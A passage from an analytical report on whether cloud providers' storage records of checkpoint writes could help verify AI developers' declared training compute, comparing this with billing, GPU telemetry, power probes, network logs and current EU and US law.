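If Reflection had saved only once a day and kept no other copies, the run would have been nearly impossible to complete. With random failures every 4.7 hours on average, the chance of 24 hours passing without one is below 1%. A developer who wants to write to shared storage only once a day therefore needs copies on the training machines that allow recovery from nearly all failures.

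Suppose those copies had handled 95% of Beam's recoveries. The other 5% matches the share of failures in Meta's Llama run that disabled a whole machine. About five recoveries would then have needed the daily copy, which would have been 12 hours old on average:

103 × 0.05 × 12 hours ≈ 62 hours, or 13% of the run

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts the retail price of this type of GPU at $5.00 an hour, so 62 hours on 6,144 of them would cost $1.9 million. For a very large cloud company that owns its GPUs, at $2.31 an hour, the loss would be about $0.9 million. Other assumptions give very different answers:

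| Recoveries that need the shared copy | Time between shared copies | Repeated work | Share of the run | Cost at $5 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 hour | 2.6 hours | 0.5% | $0.1 million |
| 5% | 6 hours | 15 hours | 3% | $0.5 million |
| 5% | 1 day | 62 hours | 13% | $1.9 million |
| 1% | 1 day | 12 hours | 3% | $0.4 million |
| 1% | 1 week | 87 hours | 18% | $2.7 million |
| 10% | 1 day | 124 hours | 25% | $3.8 million |

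The larger losses in the table are too low, because a run can fail again while it is repeating lost work.

The 5% is also only a guess for Beam. Keeping a second copy in another machine's memory could bring it well below 1%. *FFTrainer* calculates that its in-memory copies would be enough for recovery more than 99% of the time over a 12-hour period, even with 10,000 machines. Beam's run lasted about 40 such periods, so by that estimate it would, on average, have needed the shared copy at most 0.4 times and lost about five hours.

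That calculation assumes machine failures are independent, but Beam's were not. Reflection reports several power events that made the entire fleet unusable. It does not say how many happened during pretraining. If three did, and each erased every copy in memory, going back to a daily copy each time would have set the run back 36 hours in total, or 7% of its length. A customer who also kept copies on the machines' own disks could avoid most of this loss.

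Corrupted training state pushes the cost the other way. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), Meta's engineers report that numerical errors and silent data corruption caused 37, or 5.5%, of the unexpected interruptions in a run on about 32,000 GPUs. They traced these to seven machines, after investigations that took from several hours to several days. Since such errors can also reach the copies in memory, adding a similar share to the original 5% gives roughly the last row of the table.

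Saving fewer copies can also delay the discovery of problems. Chen and colleagues report that ByteDance's tests of unfinished models found 156 serious regressions in 19 training tasks over 30 days, or about eight per task. If a developer tested once a day instead of every five hours, each regression would go unnoticed for about 9.5 hours longer on average. With eight regressions a month, the delays would add up to more than three days of training on a model that has already gone wrong. A developer could avoid these delays by sending weights directly to the test machines.

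A customer could also combine the two approaches by spreading each daily copy over the whole day. Beam's checkpoints would then arrive at 89 MB/s, a rate that ordinary logs could easily produce. But the newest complete copy would be 36 hours old on average, which would triple the expected loss to 185 hours, or 38% of the run and $5.7 million. The operator would still find at least 7.7 TB in storage, and 7.7 TB of new data every day.

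### Storage that the provider does not run

A customer can avoid nearly all these costs by keeping the same schedule of full checkpoints but writing them somewhere else, such as shared storage built from the training machines' own disks. WEKA's *NeuralMesh Axon overview* describes a commercial product that does this. Its file system uses part of each GPU server's processor and disk capacity and needs at least 32 servers. The software adds four pieces of recovery data for every 16 pieces of ordinary data and places them in different groups of machines. With standard coding, the file system can lose any four of the 20 pieces without losing the data.

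For Beam, the recovery data would increase each checkpoint from 7.7 TB to 9.6 TB. Spread over 1,536 machines, that is about 6 GB each, which a modern server can easily hold. The storage would still work like an ordinary shared file system for the training software, and any machine could read the files after a failure. If the customer rented bare machines and ran the storage software itself, the provider would have no storage records.

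People buy such products for ordinary reasons. Blocks and Files' *WEKA ports NeuralMesh to a GPU server's local SSDs* reports that the AI developer Cohere has installed this one in its GPU servers, and lists savings in rack space, power and cooling among the benefits. Hiding checkpoints from a storage operator in this way can therefore cost less than leaving them visible.

Gradients would hide most of this traffic on the network between the machines. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of Beam's model exchanges about 1 TB of gradients at every step, or 250 TB between saves. The 9.6 TB for a checkpoint is less than 4% of that.

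A customer can also buy storage from a company other than its GPU provider. Reflection kept its prepared training data in Google's cloud storage and copied it to the training cluster. If a developer instead copied checkpoints from the cluster to another company's storage, that company would see the bursts but not the GPUs, while the GPU provider would see only outgoing traffic alongside the GPU activity. Either company could miss what the two sets of records would show together. This costs more than using local disks because it requires a second company's storage and a fast enough connection. Saving Beam's checkpoints every 13 minutes would need about 10 GB/s.

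A customer that ran its own storage would need its own skilled staff to keep it working. Beam's file storage, on a VAST cluster, became slow or unreachable several times, and Reflection's partners fixed it. The customer would also have to copy at least the finished weights elsewhere before giving up the machines. These inconveniences are small compared with repeating 13% of a run that costs about $15 million at retail prices.

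If the provider runs the only available storage and controls every connection out of the cluster, the customer has to choose among the more expensive options above. Few providers have that much control over customers who rent bare machines.

### Determined customers and ordinary ones

Storage telemetry is weak evidence when a well-funded customer has planned to hide its checkpoint writes. The customer can choose its storage before training starts, using commercial products at little cost, and the provider would see no obvious sign that anything was missing.

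Most customers don't plan to hide their checkpoint writes. The 931 jobs in Lockwood's survey were easy to find because the people running them chose the storage and schedule that suited their work. A customer who breaks a reporting rule carelessly or unknowingly will probably leave the same traces. A customer who decides to hide only after training has begun probably will too, because the provider may already have weeks of records that the customer cannot alter. The signal's overall usefulness depends on what share of large customers plan from the start to hide their writes, which nobody has measured.

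The two kinds of customer also look alike when no bursts appear. Customers use in-memory recovery, local disks and slower drains for ordinary engineering reasons, and all of these reduce or spread out the writes. A customer who uses the GPUs for something other than training may write no checkpoints.

A sudden change in a customer's writes is also ambiguous. Reflection relaunched Beam's pretraining for the last 20% of the steps with several improvements, including a different checkpoint frequency, which together raised the share of time spent on useful steps from 73.2% to 92.3%. A storage operator would have seen a customer stop for a while and come back with a new pattern of writes, but couldn't have told from the storage records that the purpose was to waste less time.

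## What could cloud providers and regulators do with this evidence?

Storage records can help a cloud provider decide which customers to ask about unexplained changes in their writes, and check the answers, but these records are too weak to prove that a customer has broken a rule. So far, the main proposals for monitoring AI training rely on other evidence, and the law relies mostly on what developers report about themselves.

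### What researchers have proposed

Heim and colleagues would give cloud providers two technical tasks. Workload classification means working out what kind of job a customer is running, such as training or inference. Compute accounting means estimating how many operations the customer used. They think providers can do both for very large jobs. In interviews, six commercial providers indicated that they often collect the data needed for these tasks in order to understand and optimize customers' workloads.

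The evidence that classification works was weaker. Classifiers trained on records from an MIT supercomputer distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists reliable classification that protects customers' privacy as an unsolved problem. It also raises the question of how a classifier could still work when customers add misleading activity or split a job among several accounts and providers.

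Later proposals mostly look for evidence closer to the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would measure their own activity and sign the result, so that a regulator could confirm which chip it came from. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms. Ansari considers cloud billing records usable now, but thinks tamper-resistant meters inside chips need years of development.

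None of Baker and colleagues' six sources or Ansari's 20 mechanisms uses storage records. One likely reason is that Baker and colleagues wanted methods that would work against a state determined to hide its training, and such a state could easily keep its checkpoints on storage that outsiders cannot monitor. Storage records are better suited to domestic regulation, where a provider has many ordinary customers and already keeps the logs.

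### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model whose training passes 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Developers of general-purpose models must also document the number of parameters, training time and compute, and show regulators this documentation on request, unless the model is open-source and below the threshold. Storage records could help check the number of parameters and the training time, but the Act does not require cloud providers to check developers' figures or hand over storage data.

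In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also directed the Department of Commerce to make cloud providers report such runs by foreign customers. In January 2024 the department proposed rules for this that would also have required providers to verify every foreign customer's identity. Heim and colleagues describe the rules as covering customers' identities and large training runs, not storage. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the proposed rules' provisions on AI training. Bills before Congress would create new duties for frontier developers, but none had become law by early December 2026.

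Ansari concludes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers to report their own compute figures, and that none has set up an independent technical check.

### Asking, checking and proving

A provider only choosing which customers to question can accept many false alarms, because each one requires just a message and a reply. In the invented example of 1,000 large customers, a detector flagged 59, about 50 of them wrongly. Questioning those 50 unnecessarily would be a nuisance, but mistakenly reporting them to a regulator could do real harm. Heim and colleagues compare such questions to a bank asking a client to explain an unusual payment.

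Missed runs are the bigger problem at this stage, since a provider will not question a customer it never notices. Billing records are a better starting point than storage records because few customers rent enough GPUs to train a very large model. Storage records can then help separate customers who are training from those who are serving a finished model, but a provider should not rule out training just because it sees no bursts of writes.

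Checking a declaration requires more precision, but the customer can supply much of what the provider would otherwise have to guess. If a customer declares its optimizer and number formats along with its model size, the provider can calculate how large each checkpoint should be. This calculation was almost exact for Olmo, so a provider could reasonably question a checkpoint whose size differs from the calculation by more than a few percent. But a match shows only that the declaration is consistent with the checkpoint size, because a customer could understate the number of parameters and overstate the bytes saved for each.

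Evidence used to prove a breach must be almost free of error. The EU threshold is a number of training operations, which nobody can work out from a checkpoint's size alone. Nobody has measured the detectors' error rates, so a provider could not tell a court how reliable its method was. Storage records could cast doubt on a statement that training stopped on a certain day, but an investigator would still need training logs, code or the checkpoints themselves.

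### Comparing one customer's records

Suppose a customer rents 4,096 GPUs for 45 days, each with the same top speed as Beam's. It declares that it trained a dense model of 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens in the first 30 days, then used the GPUs for testing and serving. It also declares that it saved 14 bytes per parameter every 30 minutes. By the usual estimate, training took

6 × 200 billion × 8 trillion = 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations

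This is 4% below the EU threshold, and the GPUs would have needed to average 40% of their top speed, which is plausible. The provider then compares the declaration with its own records:

| | Declaration | Billing | Storage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 30 of training, 15 of other use | 45 | Regular drains for 45 |
| GPU-hours | 2.9 million for training | 4.4 million in total | Not recorded |
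| Size of each checkpoint | 2.8 TB | Not recorded | 2.8 TB |
| Number of checkpoints | 1,440 | Not recorded | 2,160 |
| Total checkpoint volume | 4.0 PB | Not recorded | 6.0 PB |

Checkpoint writes to storage continued for 15 days after the declared end of training, and the customer wrote 2 PB more than its declaration implies. If it kept training the same model at the same speed, the total would be 1.44 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. Billing alone gives no reason to doubt the declaration, because a GPU-hour costs the same for training and serving. The checkpoint size is also consistent with the declaration.

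There could be an innocent explanation, such as the customer abandoning its first attempt after 15 days and starting again, or training a second model of the same size. A run that starts from scratch has no checkpoint to load, so the provider could look for a point where drains resumed without a large read beforehand. The provider would settle the question much faster with the customer's own logs.

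The same checkpoints also fit a model of 350 billion parameters trained with Muon, at eight bytes per parameter. Training it on 8 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The GPUs would have to average 70% of their top speed to finish in 30 days, but only 47% to finish in 45. The longer run of drains therefore also makes a false declaration of model size more plausible.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests a more general test, in which a data center has to show that its unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. In this example, the disputed 15 days account for 1.5 million GPU-hours, enough for another 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% of top speed. Added to the declared training, that would exceed the threshold, so the provider has good reason to ask what the GPUs were doing.

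### Checkpoints kept as evidence

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a different use for saved weights, based on their contents rather than the traffic. Built-in software on each AI chip would occasionally record the weights in the chip's memory and compute a hash, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. The developer would separately keep a transcript of the run, with its training data, settings and intermediate checkpoints.

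Inspectors would later collect the records from a sample of chips and ask the developer which training run produced those weights. To test the answer, they could load one checkpoint from the transcript, repeat the training steps that followed, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. This test requires full checkpoints. Because transcripts contain a developer's most valuable secrets, Shavit suggests running it on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

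Inspectors would not have to repeat the whole run. If a developer has falsified a share *p* of the records and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses this formula for a related scheme based on network traffic. For a run like Beam's, with about 1,900 intervals between checkpoints, checking 59 random intervals would give a 95% chance of catching a developer who had falsified 5% of them. Repeating those 59 intervals would take about 3% of the original computation.

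But the developer would have to keep every checkpoint, which for Beam would fill about 14.6 PB. Keeping one in ten would reduce that to 1.5 PB, but each check would then cover ten times as many steps, so 59 checks would repeat almost a third of the training.

The repeated steps also have to give the same result. ByteDance relies on exact repetition when it rolls back to test new code, so exact repetition is possible at least on a developer's own cluster. On other hardware, small differences in rounding can accumulate, and inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept. A dishonest developer could try to hide changes within that margin. According to Ansari, Shavit left the design of a secure and efficient protocol to future work.

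Storage records could help inspectors check a developer's training transcript. If the provider's log showed 2,160 checkpoints and the transcript listed only 1,440, inspectors would know to ask about the other 720. The log would also make it harder for a developer to invent a transcript afterwards, because the transcript would have to match the files and dates in the log.

### Evidence from GPUs, power and the network

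GPU measurements show more directly than checkpoint writes do whether a customer is training. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs can provide every second, including power, temperature and memory use (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). In ordinary workloads on nine GPU models, their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the runs that were not training. None of the readings comes from storage, although one measures traffic between the GPU and its host and might register a checkpoint leaving the GPU.

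A provider could use this classifier to recheck customers whose storage writes looked suspicious. If the two methods made mistakes independently, the classifier would wrongly confirm only one or two of the 50 false alarms in the earlier example. But both methods might misclassify the same unusual simulation, so more false alarms could remain.

Software reads these values from the GPU, and a customer who controls that software could replace them with readings from an innocent job. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 GPU and measuring the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for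 language models that were not in its training data. The optimizer's update was especially easy to recognize because it causes a brief dip in power.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. Hiding checkpoint writes can slow it by almost nothing. But they tested only one GPU, with models of at most 21 billion parameters, and someone has to install and guard the probes. A storage operator needs no new equipment, and its records give some idea of the model's size, which the classifier does not estimate.

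Network traffic can show which machines are working on the same job, even when the customer rents bare machines and runs its own storage. Cankaya and colleagues propose recording hashes of everything that enters or leaves a data center, so that an inspector can later demand the original data and check it in a secure facility. Their device would sit on the data center's external links, so it would record a checkpoint sent to another site but not one written to storage in the same building.

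| Evidence | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours billed | The most compute a customer could have used | Does not separate training from serving |
| GPU readings | Whether the GPUs are training | A customer who controls the machine may falsify them |
| Power probes | Whether the GPUs are training | Need physical access and have had little testing |
| Network traffic | Which machines work together | Many kinds of traffic share the same links |
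| Storage records | Size of the saved state and dates of the run | A customer can store checkpoints elsewhere |

### Objections and replies

Many developers keep the size of their models secret, and checkpoint records could reveal it to a competitor. Google, for example, develops its own models and also rents computing to Anthropic, so Google's storage records could give it a rough idea of a rival's model size and progress.

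Providers already have these records, and VAST has studied similar ones to work out how much bandwidth storage needs. A legal duty to look for training runs would give providers a reason to analyze them for every large customer and keep the results. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep detailed records confidential and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This limits what the government learns, but doesn't stop a provider's own AI division from looking at the records. Preventing that would require strict separation within the provider, or an outside auditor who compares the records and reports only whether they match.

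Foreign customers may worry more about the US government. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest that if a customer is from an allied country, the provider could report to that country's government instead. This would help only where the two governments had an agreement, and customers from other countries might move to providers with fewer reporting duties.

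Small providers may have the logs but struggle to afford the staff to build a classifier, interpret unusual cases and answer regulators. Heim and colleagues would limit the duties to clusters capable of training frontier models, which would exempt most small companies. They also propose open-source tools and suggest that providers with similar hardware pool their labeled records. Comparing a declaration with measured bytes would be a cheaper first step than automatic classification because it needs little more than a spreadsheet.

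The importance of false alarms depends on what the provider does next. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to accept more false alarms than a provider that wants to keep its customers. Heim and colleagues propose that providers collect declarations from customers and investigate doubtful cases before reporting anyone. These steps would catch many mistakes, but they depend on customers being willing to explain work they may have good reason to keep private.

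This intrusion would mostly affect honest customers, because determined evaders can easily avoid it. Supporters can reply that the checks would still catch careless reporting and make a false declaration harder to keep consistent. That may justify comparing existing records with a declaration the law already requires, but it is a weak reason to collect new data about every customer's storage.
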